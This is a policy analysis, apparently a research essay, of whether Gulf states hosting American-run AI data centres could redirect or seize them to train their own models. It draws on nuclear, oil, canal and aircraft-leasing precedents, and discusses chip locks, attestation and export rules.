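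Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* distinguishes four aims for which a country might want domestic compute: running AI only for sensitive or critical tasks, such as managing a power grid; running all the AI its economy uses; training specialised models, for example for its armed forces; and training frontier models. A state can be ready for one of these and years away from another. The default target for latent compute is a frontier model, but the target also has to specify a date, because matching the best model available when the state decides to go ahead is easier than matching the best one available when the training run ends.

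**Within what time.** Without a time limit, latency is no different from what Sagan calls self-sufficiency, since a rich state could eventually build or buy almost anything. No failure would disprove a claim of latency, because the state could always succeed later. The time needed also depends on the stock of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a country that secretly resumes development during an agreed pause, starting six months behind the leader. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. If it waits until two years into the pause while its stock of chips grows, it needs 5.7 months instead of 12. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the result shows why an estimate of breakout time should state the date on which the breakout starts.

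A prediction that a host could break out quickly should name who would oppose it, because otherwise any failure can be explained away as outside interference. With the operator's help, a host could start a run almost at once. Without it, the host might face locked machines, and if the American government also opposed the takeover, the host might lose access to spare parts and future chips. Iran's opponents could inspect its centrifuges, impose sanctions and eventually bomb, but Iranians ran the machines. At a hosted cluster, the first opponent is the company that runs them.

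A complete claim might be that the UAE could use the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to match the best open-weight model of December 2026 within nine months, even if OpenAI and Oracle objected, provided the United States imposed no embargo. The figures are illustrative, and the claim may well be false, but engineers could estimate each part of it and show where it fails, as outsiders did with Iran's centrifuges.

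### What latent compute is easily confused with

Compute sovereignty is about present ownership. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) defines it by who owns the chips and data centres that do a country's processing. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) measures a nation's position by its computing power for AI agents and its record of producing successive generations of frontier models. The United States scores very highly on both and has little need for latent capability, because its companies already train frontier models. A host state that owns none of the chips on its soil can still have latent compute if it could take them over and use them in time.

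Smuggling moves chips to a third country, with or without the host's knowledge. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A host that wants a training run has little reason to move anything, since it needs the power supply, the cooling and the links between chips as much as the chips themselves. In remote rental, the chips stay where they are and a customer in a third country logs in. Just Security lists who will have remote access among the details that the Gulf deals left unclear. If such a customer secretly trained a model, the customer's capability would grow, and the host might not know.

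Stealing model weights removes the need to train a model, and it could be done over a network from anywhere. Hatz reports that the spread of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A host state could gain both weights and compute if it took over a cluster while an American model was stored on it, but securing either one would not by itself protect the other.

A host can also gain leverage by threatening to destroy a cluster or cut its power. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that American allies could threaten to destroy US data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. A host could carry out such threats without being able to use the chips, so this leverage isn't evidence of latent compute.

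### Chips and centrifuges

In the usual version of the analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a cluster to an enrichment plant and trained weights to enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few actors have in sufficient quantity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both are expensive and countable, and have peaceful and harmful uses. Clusters and enrichment plants are also both fenced and guarded. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips.

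AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that suppliers can't restrict other countries' access to chips as effectively as they can to fissile material, and cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China. This is a serious problem for a non-proliferation regime, but it matters less to latency in the Gulf because the supplier has agreed to deliver the chips there.

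Enriched uranium lasts, so a state that enriches slowly gets closer to a bomb each month even if its plant never improves. Chips, by contrast, break down and fall behind newer ones, as Leicht points out, and a country can't stockpile their output as it can oil. It can store a finished model, but the model loses value as rivals improve theirs. A state hedging with chips therefore has to keep buying them, and a Gulf state would have to buy from much the same suppliers whose clusters it might one day take. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training and that the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals.

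Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to a stock of low-enriched uranium. Someone else has already done much of the training, so a state that starts from one has less left to do, at least if it isn't aiming for a much more capable model. But nobody can cap the number of copies of a published file the way the 2015 agreement could cap Iran's uranium stock.

AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg planning figure for a bomb. AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. It accepts that superintelligence might create a sharp threshold, but calls the concept unproven. Nuclear thresholds are partly a matter of choice too, as the very different estimates for Japan showed. But the standard for a frontier model rises every few months, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb.

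Chips and centrifuges are both reusable, but they differ in what they produce. Each additional bomb needs another bomb's worth of uranium, while a trained model can be copied with almost no additional resources. The cluster that trained the model can then run the copies, and how much work they can do depends on how many chips are available.

More important for a host's incentives, a captured cluster is useful before any training run has finished, whereas a half-enriched stock of uranium is not a weapon. A host that gained control of a working cluster could immediately load an open-weight model and use it for intelligence analysis or software development. Part of the benefit of breaking out would therefore come early, even if the host never produced a national frontier model. But the host could run the same open-weight model on its own chips, so at first it would gain more capacity rather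 than a better model.

The UAE gave up the most worrying kind of nuclear plant when it renounced enrichment, but it could still generate nuclear electricity. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no comparable line between peaceful and military technology. The closest AI comes is a cluster with slower links, which are enough for inference but less suitable for a large training run.

Detection is generally harder for AI chips than for uranium, but in one respect it is easier for a hosted cluster. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. It does suggest that inspectors could keep accounts of specialised chips, as they do of uranium. If a host openly seized a cluster, the operator would know at once because its own jobs would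 stop. States that tried to build a bomb in secret, by contrast, had a chance of hiding a plant for years.

### Three cases

A state that owns idle chips seems the simplest case. Leicht wrote in 2025 that many middle powers were planning to build 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years with little idea of what to do with them. Such a state has no foreign operator to overcome, so d is short, and it could start running open-weight models or training specialised ones fairly soon. Whether it could train a frontier model is much less certain. Leicht notes that, with the possible exception of xAI, ambitious attempts to catch up with the frontier had failed despite heavy spending, and he sees talent as a major obstacle. The same chips therefore count as latent compute for a modest target but may not for a frontier one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that this could change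 if AI systems could automate AI research, because breakout times might then be very short even with limited compute. Humain's own cloud is the closest Gulf example, although the state would have to displace the customers who use its chips.

A state that uses capacity abroad has the opposite problem. Core42, one of the UAE's two main AI computing companies, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. Its staff may have full use of the machines, but a frontier training run takes months, and the American authorities could stop one long before it finished. If they opposed the run, these sites would not be latent compute for the UAE, whatever their size. If they approved it, the UAE would have no need to break out. The sites could count as latent compute if the Americans did not notice the run, because Core42 could then copy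 the finished weights to the UAE.

The third case is a cluster on the host's territory that the host can't log in to. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* argues that an agreement could put many data centres in the Middle East, and let the host countries profit from them, without "handing" them the compute in any meaningful sense. During the Cold War, the United States sold supercomputers to the Soviet Union for weather forecasting only, and OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war* describes how it required permanent foreign monitors to make sure nobody used them for nuclear simulations. That was a weaker restriction than shutting the host out completely, because Soviet scientists could still use the machines under supervision.

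Such a host has the building, the electricity and perhaps legal title to the chips. Whether it has latent compute depends almost entirely on d. If it could never operate the machines itself, it has no latent compute, even with 253,000 H100-equivalents on site. If it could do so within a few weeks, with most of the chips still working, it would be in nearly the same position as a state with its own idle chips, and the main obstacles would again be talent and the size of the training run.

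## Possessing a cluster and commanding it

A state possesses a cluster when it physically controls the building and the machines in it, and commands the cluster when it can decide which jobs run and make them run. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly describes control over AI infrastructure as the ability to observe the system and to make, validate and act on decisions about it. A host state already has possession in the sense that its police could close the site at any time. The delay d in the formula for breakout time is mostly the time the state needs to get from possession to command, which depends on how much of what the cluster needs the state already controls.

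### From the land to the job

Running a job on a chip depends on several parties. The contracts for the Gulf sites aren't public, so the table shows how responsibilities are usually divided when an American company runs a cluster in a building owned by the host state or a company based there.

| Layer | Who normally holds it | Loss if that party walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The host state, through state-backed companies and utilities | Everything, at once |
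| Racks and cooling | The building's owner, with maintenance by the equipment makers | Repairs slow down, and the machines stop if the cooling fails |
| Network | The operator inside the cluster, local telecoms companies outside it | The cables and switches stay, but access to their settings may go |
| Firmware and drivers | Nvidia and the server makers write them, and the operator installs them | Fixes and updates |
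| Scheduling software | The operator | The system that assigns jobs to chips |
| Credentials and encryption keys | The operator | Administrators' access, and all encrypted data |
| Spare parts | Nvidia, the server makers and the operator's stores | Little at first, then a growing share of the machines |
| Operating staff | The operator and its contractors | The knowledge of how this cluster works and fails |

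The host's side holds the bottom two layers. They let it stop the cluster but not use it.

Training depends on the network, because the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the model. Even if the host couldn't get the links between cabinets working, each cabinet could still run a finished model, so the host is likely to gain command of a cluster for inference before it does for training.

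Firmware is the built-in program that starts a chip or circuit board, and a driver is the software through which a computer sends work to the chip. Nvidia writes both for its own chips. If it withdrew, the installed versions would normally go on working, but Nvidia would no longer fix their faults. Scheduling software decides which job gets which chips. Many clusters use free versions, but large AI companies adapt theirs heavily. A host that started with a basic version would probably waste more of the chips' time, which would lower u in the formula.

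Credentials are the passwords and digital certificates that identify an administrator, and encryption keys make stored data readable. An operator can keep both outside the host country. If it withdrew the keys, the host could not read the data stored on the site, including any American model weights. The effect of withdrawing the credentials is harder to assess because it depends on how the operator set up the machines and whether the owner has its own means of access.

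A shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 3,750 would have failed after nine months, leaving 96 per cent working. But a single failure can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips, and someone then has to find the fault, isolate the machine and restart the job from its last saved copy. A host without people who can do this would have trouble from the first day, even with plenty of spare parts. Both Gulf states have some such people, since Humain and G42's subsidiary Core42 run their own clouds, though on a smaller scale than Stargate UAE.

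### The same 100,000 chips under three arrangements

Suppose that 100,000 GB300s stand in one building in Abu Dhabi.

If a state-backed company owns and runs the clusters, it controls every layer except those that Nvidia and other equipment makers supply. The government can order its own staff to stop the customers' jobs and start a national one. It can begin without Nvidia's permission, though it still needs Nvidia for updates and replacement chips. American companies sell products that move a country in this direction. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, surveyed the "sovereignty" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure.

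If a company the host government controls owns the chips but an American company runs them, the government has title to machines it can't log in to. If the operator refuses an order and leaves, the host must find its own administrators, regain access, set up the network and install a scheduler. Ownership helps somewhat, because the owner has the technical documents and purchase contracts, and may have negotiated the right to put its own engineers in the building or to take over if the operator fails to perform.

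If an American company both owns and runs the chips, the host faces the same technical work with fewer of these advantages. The operator may have kept local engineers away from the machines altogether. The host would also lack legal title to the chips, so the owner could sue to recover them. Suppliers would be more reluctant to service equipment that a court might treat as stolen.

The number of chips, N, and their speed, r, are the same in every case. The delay is much shorter when the host already runs the cluster, and whether the host or an American operator runs it probably matters more than which of them owns it.

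This creates a problem for the usual measures of who controls AI computing. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, measures control at three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The researchers examined nine public cloud providers with roughly 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. A country's position can differ from level to level, and Hawkins and colleagues think which level matters most depends on what its government wants. For example, data centres at home make the supply of computing more secure even if foreigners own them.

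For a public cloud provider such as AWS, the owner and the operator are usually the same company, so the middle level covers both. At a hosted cluster they may differ, so the level has to be split.

| Arrangement | Territory | Owner | Operator | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-owned and host-run | Host | Host | Host | American |
| Host-owned and American-run | Host | Host | American | American |
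| American-owned and American-run | Host | American | American | American |

In every row of the table, the host state possesses the cluster because it is on the host's territory, but the operator mainly commands it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* gives an initial estimate, from public data, that American companies operate 48 per cent of the 775 data centre projects outside the United States in its dataset, weighted by investment value as a proxy for computing power. It argues that these operators give Washington a way to regulate chips that have already left the country, which export controls can't easily do. In a dispute with the host, this works only while the operator is in place. After the operator leaves, American influence depends on how much the host still needs it.

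### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine was in a comparable position with nuclear weapons from 1991 to 1994. The collapse of the Soviet Union left it host to the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also hosted 44 long-range bombers with their cruise missiles and almost 2,900 smaller tactical weapons. It sent the tactical weapons to Russia by mid-1992.

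Command of the long-range weapons stayed in Moscow. In December 1991 most of the former Soviet republics placed them under a joint command. The Russian president was to decide on their use in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the text in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow journal. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* calls this a right of veto, but Ukraine had no technical means of enforcing it. The leaders were to consult over a special telephone line, and President Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

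Ukraine's government wanted a button that would block a missile launch from its territory. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told the government that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. President Kravchuk had to settle for exchanging codes with the general who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. This gave Kravchuk a say only if the general chose to consult him after receiving a launch order from Moscow.

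Ukraine acquired almost everything short of command. Kravchuk declared "administrative" control over the strategic forces in April 1992, and some of the missile and bomber troops began taking the Ukrainian military oath. By mid-1993 the guards at the central warhead stores had taken it too, according to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022), although the top missile commanders kept to the Soviet oath until early 1994. In December 1992 the foreign ministry claimed ownership of all the warheads' components but said Ukraine had refrained from seeking control over them. US Secretary of State James Baker had drawn the same distinction a year earlier, saying that the new states could work out a common authority over the weapons but that the United States opposed any additional independent command.

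Experts disagreed about how long Ukraine would need to take command. Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, thought in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) that it might be able to aim a credible missile force at Moscow within several months if Russia did not interfere, but he warned that Russia might resist with force. Senior Russian officers told TIME that breaking the codes would take an estimated six months to a year. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite published estimates of six to 18 months, and conclude that Ukraine could have gained command and that the open questions were how long it would take and what it would cost.

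The estimates partly depended on which weapons people had in mind. Ukraine had built the SS-24s itself, but their minimum range of 2,700 km was too long for targets in European Russia. The SS-19s could hit Moscow, but Ukraine hadn't built them, their fuel was toxic, and their service life was due to end in 1998. The bombers' cruise missiles had the weakest safeguards, though Blair reported that Russia was believed to have already removed some of their guidance parts. The Russian officers may also have exaggerated, since Western alarm put pressure on Ukraine to disarm.

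Even if Ukraine had gained command, it would have had trouble maintaining the weapons. Its space agency put the cost of a new SS-24 guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory at $3 billion. Russia had been responsible for servicing the warheads. A Ukrainian minister told the Los Angeles Times in March 1993 that Moscow had suspended this work a year earlier to force Ukraine to give up the weapons. TIME reported instead that Ukraine was turning Russian engineers away, but in either case the missiles went without proper maintenance.

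Nobody found out which estimate was right. The Federation of American Scientists records that Ukraine at first announced that it intended to obtain operational control, but Kravchuk later said his government never seriously considered it, and a former chief of the General Staff said his officers never received orders to plan for it. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to disarm in return for security assurances and compensation for the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, and it joined the NPT that December.

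Ukraine's experience shows that a state can house, guard and claim to own a strategic technology for more than two years without commanding it. Possession alone can still be worth something, since Ukraine obtained compensation for weapons it couldn't fire. Most of the experts thought a capable state could take command in months rather than decades, even if a superpower had designed the locks to prevent it.

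An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, argues that Ukraine's most important asset was its scientists and arms industry, which could have established control over parts of the arsenal it inherited. Kazakhstan also inherited missiles, 104 of them with 1,040 warheads, but it had no missile industry and couldn't count on the loyalty of the officers, who were mostly Slavs. Budjeryn judges that seizing and retargeting the missiles would have been nearly impossible for Kazakhstan. The Gulf states are more like Kazakhstan than Ukraine, because they design neither the chips nor the firmware, and the operator's engineers would be unlikely to change sides the way some Ukrainian troops did.

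In other ways a cluster should be easier to take over than a missile. Soviet engineers designed their weapons so that nobody could use them without Moscow's codes, whereas Nvidia designs chips for any paying customer to use, and much of the software is free. But a cluster is harder to use than a missile once a state commands it. Missiles can deter while they sit in their silos, but a training run needs thousands of machines to work together for months. The Ukrainian estimates are therefore poor evidence of how many months a host would need.

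### Locks that exist and locks that people have proposed

Today's AI chips have no publicly known equivalent of the Soviet launch codes. They do have attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity to a distant computer using a secret key inside it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the feature is already in commercial use. If a chip fails the check, the remote party can refuse to send it data or work, but the chip isn't disabled and can still run whatever its local administrators load.

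Attestation can also help establish roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away for each millisecond the reply takes. A four-millisecond reply puts it within 600 km. Real signals are slower and take detours, which makes the limit less precise. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports that a start-up tested the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers in Google's data centres, and located the chip to within 500 km.

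Location checks would do little to protect a hosted cluster, though. They are meant to catch smuggling, and a host that took over a cluster would leave the chips where they were, so the checks would still correctly place them in Abu Dhabi.

A lock could stop a takeover only if it responded to who was using the chips. One proposal is licensing, which would make a chip slow down or stop unless its digital permit was renewed regularly. A remote disabling command would be more direct. Kellerman also describes suggestions from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang that chips could shut themselves down in an unauthorised place, work only alongside approved chips, and carry seals against tampering. There is no public evidence that the chips going to the Gulf have any of these features.

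The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, thinks location checks could be ready in as little as six months, since current processors already contain the necessary key. It estimates the checks would need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Critics of the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require such checks, reply that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Licensing and remote disabling would take more work than location checks, and chips already installed might never get either.

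Nvidia rejects remote disabling. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia does accept monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use. The post was still on its website a year later.

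Nvidia published the denial soon after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible tracking in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to deny having a hidden switch, and outsiders can't easily verify the claim. But such a switch would also be a great risk for a company that sells to governments worldwide. The denial is probably true, but a host planning a takeover could not be certain of it.

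### Inert hardware or working chips

Some people expect a departing operator to leave the host with inert hardware, which wouldn't require a kill switch. Kellerman compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that several allies fly. The F-35 has no kill switch either, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates and mapping data that come through the United States, and Washington could cut them off. An operator could do much the same to a cluster, and more quickly, by withdrawing its staff, credentials and keys. From the first day, none of the host's people could log in to the machines.

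The opposing view is that a state with unlimited physical access will eventually get the chips working. It has the machines, the electricity and as much time as it wants, and it can hire engineers who have run similar equipment elsewhere. The F-35 comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an air force needs new mapping data for new missions, while a cluster can train a model on data the host already holds, using the firmware and drivers already installed.

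For the chips going to the Gulf in 2026, the second view seems closer to the truth. The operator's main defences are its people and its passwords, and neither permanently changes the chips, so the host would probably recover a large share of them unless the operator damaged the equipment before leaving. The first view is right about the data, because controlling the building does not break good encryption, and American model weights could stay unreadable permanently. The first view might also become right about the chips if later generations came with a licence that only the maker could renew.

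However, a state that wants a frontier model needs to get the cluster running quickly, not just "sooner or later". Ukraine's foreign ministry estimated that the inherited warheads had five to ten years of service life left, so they would have lost only part of their value in an 18-month delay. A host that took 18 months to get a cluster running would have chips at least a generation older than those its rivals were installing, and would not yet have begun training.

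## Redirection and seizure: the routes, the precedents and the price

A host government could take command of a cluster by redirection or seizure. Redirection means using the cluster's capacity for the host's own purposes while the operator stays in place, and it doesn't require soldiers. Seizure means taking physical and legal possession against the operator's will. Redirection is usually faster because the operator's engineers and passwords are still there, and it can be partial. A host that wants more computing also has milder options, such as using its own chips or bargaining for a larger share.

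### Four routes to the chips

The times in the table are rough judgements, since no host state has yet tried to take over an AI cluster.

| Route | Legal position | Who would notice | Time to useful computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use capacity the host owns or rents | Usually lawful, within licence and rental terms | Displaced customers, and the provider if the host rents | Days to weeks |
| Renegotiate the shares | Lawful if both sides agree | The partners and Washington, in advance | Months to years |
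| Order the operator to hand over capacity | Lawful at home, but probably a breach of contract | The operator at once, the public perhaps later | Days, if the operator obeys |
| Seize the cluster | Breach of contract, and of international law if the host pays nothing | Everyone, within hours | Hours for the building, probably months for the machines |

A host state's quietest option is to use its own chips. The United States has recently made this much easier for the UAE, but not for Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has allowed Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule sets no end date for the agencies, while G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until 6 April 2027.

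The export licences for earlier chip shipments to G42 imposed security conditions. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that new shipments no longer carry these conditions, and that the American government can now see less of what happens in Emirati data centres. If the UAE used the newly shipped chips for a national training run, it would probably breach few American conditions, and Washington might not find out for some time. The UAE would still face practical limits, because only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before the rule changed, and the company has less talent and capacity than the large American cloud companies.

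The rule also covers transfers within the UAE, which need no licence if the final recipient and every user are on an approved list. The list includes the ministries and eight American companies, among them OpenAI and Oracle. As written, the rule would let an American operator that owned chips in Abu Dhabi hand them to the defence ministry without a US licence, although separate restrictions on particular uses and users would still apply.

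A host state can also rent the chips. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, in 2025 that a state needn't own chips to benefit from them. She was concerned that China might rent them through shell companies, but a host could do the same on its own soil. However, a cloud provider would very likely notice a customer who wanted tens of thousands of linked chips for months, and it could end the job.

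Renegotiation is slower, and the other side can see it happening. The UAE might ask for more than the fifth of the chips that press reports assigned to G42, or for a right to use idle American capacity. In 2026, however, the pressure came from the United States. The July rule lets G42 and Core42 keep their status after April 2027 only if they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control specialists said they had never seen such a clause and didn't know what would satisfy it. Incorporation in an American state might be enough, or the rule might require the sale of a majority stake, which G42 has reportedly discussed. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised majority American ownership. If that happened, most of the capacity the UAE now counts as its own would belong to an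 American-controlled company, and the UAE would have fewer chips it could use without a confrontation.

An order to the operator would be quicker. Egan observed that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can "override legislation overnight" when they think their national interests require it. A decree could, for example, make every data centre reserve a third of its capacity for the government during a war. The United States would find it hard to call the principle extreme, because its own Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders.

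The host could arrest the operator's staff or cancel their visas, while the American government could forbid the operator to comply with the host's order. If the operator obeyed the host, the host would have a working cluster within days and could try to keep the order secret. But the operator would still run the machines, so it could erase its models, tell Washington what the host was doing, or work slowly. An American-run company has obeyed a Gulf government against American interests before. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Saudi Arabia ordered the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) to cut production and stop shipments to the United States. Aramco obeyed, even though four American oil companies owned 75 per cent of it.

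International law generally lets a state expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the government would be evicting a tenant rather than expropriating foreign property.

### One owner and many tenants

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing in Just Security in 2025, thought the American government might fear that a single national project would eventually combine all the chips on the Abu Dhabi campus. They thought this fear would be strongest if G42 owned the entire cluster and American companies had only an exclusive right to rent their parts of it. They noted that the campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips at full size, and that an American official had said the most powerful training facility of 2029 could be in the UAE.

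Common ownership would make aggregation easier. If G42 owned every cluster on the campus, it could refuse to renew the leases or declare the tenants in default, and the dispute would look commercial. If five American companies each owned a cluster, the host would have to take property from all five, and each could sue and lobby Washington separately. Georgia Adamson, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that American cloud companies were operating about 80 per cent of the computing being shipped to the UAE. If the Emirati side ran the rest, taking over everything would multiply its capacity by five.

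Combining the chips would be harder than acquiring them, because each tenant would have built its own network, possibly with a different generation of chip. Without fast links between the halls, the host would have several medium-sized clusters instead of one large one, and the plan to disperse the campus makes this more likely. Because so little has been built, the risk is mainly in 2028 and later, although the partners may settle the ownership terms well before then.

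### Vernon's bargain and chips that age

The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how power moves from a foreign investor to its host, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, the first agreement favours the company, because the government needs its money and skills and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine or the oilfield, it can't take it away, so the government can demand better terms.

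The theory fits extractive industries best. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Stephen Kobrin examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms that companies and governments reached in manufacturing too, but it didn't shift steadily towards the host. It could shift that way when the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a worldwide business. An AI cluster meets neither condition, because its technology changes every year or two and it depends on a foreign supplier for replacements.

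As a rough calculation, suppose that the UAE receives the 500,000 chips a year that the two governments reportedly discussed, a fifth of them for G42, and that each year's chips are 40 per cent faster than the last. After two years, the American companies' share would have the computing power of 960,000 first-year chips. If the UAE seized that share, American suppliers would stop deliveries and the UAE would lose G42's 100,000 chips a year. Those lost deliveries would have added the same computing power in a little over three years, or in eight years if chips never improved.

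The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation omits breakdowns and the time needed to get the captured machines working, both of which make seizure less attractive. Even so, a host that seized the chips would have more computing power than a patient one for perhaps two or three years, which could be long enough for a training run. The ageing of the chips therefore weakens Vernon's argument considerably, but a government that cares mostly about the next two years might still be tempted to seize them.

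The theory also assumes that the foreign company has sunk the capital. At Stargate UAE, much of the capital is Emirati, and the buildings and power plant are worth much less without a continuing supply of American chips. The demand that G42 become American came after much of that money was committed, so the supplier raised its terms when the host already had capital at risk. TNW, a technology news site, says export control is shifting its focus from where the chips go to who owns the company holding them.

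The host's bargaining position would improve if American companies came to depend on the Gulf sites. A company that served a large part of its customers from Abu Dhabi would have trouble replacing a gigawatt of capacity quickly and would probably accept worse terms to keep it. At most 200 MW is near completion, so no American company depends on the sites that heavily yet.

### An oilfield, a canal and 400 aircraft

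Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry shows how badly a seizure can go. The British-controlled Anglo-Iranian Oil Company produced 700,000 barrels a day in Iran, a tenth of the world's output, and ran the world's largest refinery at Abadan, according to Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951). After parliament voted for nationalisation in March 1951, the British technicians left, Britain organised an embargo, and production almost stopped, according to Country Studies' *Mossadeq and Oil Nationalization*.

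Iran had expected to hire foreigners until it could train its own people. The United States, Sweden, West Germany and several other countries refused to let their technicians go to Iran, and only Italy agreed. But the lack of customers was probably a bigger problem than the lack of engineers. In 1952 the Royal Navy forced an Italian-chartered tanker carrying Iranian oil into Aden, which frightened off others. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) reports that the embargo cut Iran's oil exports to zero, and that by 1953 none of the major oil companies needed Iranian oil. That August, Britain and the United States organised the coup that removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. From 1954 a consortium of Western companies ran the industry again.

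Egypt did much better with the Suez Canal. In July 1956 President Nasser nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran it. Most of the roughly 200 pilots who guided ships through the canal were foreigners, and most of those foreigners left together in mid-September. The company and the British and French governments expected traffic to jam. Using its own pilots, some Greeks who had stayed and new recruits from abroad, Egypt got about 250 ships through in the first week, or about 36 a day, compared with an average of 40 in 1955.

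Egypt could hire or train canal pilots quickly. The canal needed few imported parts, and shipowners had a strong reason to keep using it because the alternative was to sail around Africa. Traffic stopped only when Israel, Britain and France attacked in the autumn and Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships. American pressure then forced the invaders to withdraw, the canal reopened in the spring of 1957, and Egypt agreed the next year to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds. Egypt kept the canal partly because the United States, the strongest power of the time, would not support the countries trying to take it back. A Gulf host that seized an American-run cluster would have the United States against it.

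Saudi Arabia acquired Aramco without a seizure. It bought 25 per cent in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. It avoided Iran's collapse because the American companies, which received compensation, agreed to keep supplying engineers and managers and buying the oil. Saudi production rose from about 7.5 million barrels a day in 1973 to nearly 10 million in 1980. Saudis did not fully run the business until several years after the kingdom owned it, and the company's first Saudi president took office only in 1984.

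The same method would suit a host that wanted a large AI industry by the 2030s. It would be less useful to one that wanted a particular cluster, because chips bought in the first year would be obsolete long before a seven-year purchase was complete. Because the purchase needs the seller's consent, the seller and its government could also set conditions at each stage.

The closest comparison for seizing machines that need foreign parts is Russia's treatment of leased aircraft. Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 forced foreign leasing companies to end their contracts, and they asked for their aircraft back. Russia passed a law letting its airlines re-register the planes at home, and the airlines kept more than 400, worth around $10 billion. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support, so the airlines bought parts through third countries and stripped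 others from grounded aircraft. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024. Few of the planes could safely fly to countries where a court might return them to their owners, and some Russian airlines later paid lessors to settle their claims, with the help of state money.

Like this fleet, a cluster has many identical machines, thousands of them, so a host can strip broken ones for parts. A host can also keep a cluster away from foreign courts more easily than an airliner. But Russian airlines had flown and maintained these planes for years, whereas an American operator runs the machines at Stargate UAE. Airliners also last for decades, and a ten-year-old Boeing still does the job it was built for. Russia's success is therefore better evidence of what Humain could do with its own cloud after a break with Nvidia than of what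 Abu Dhabi could do with OpenAI's cluster.

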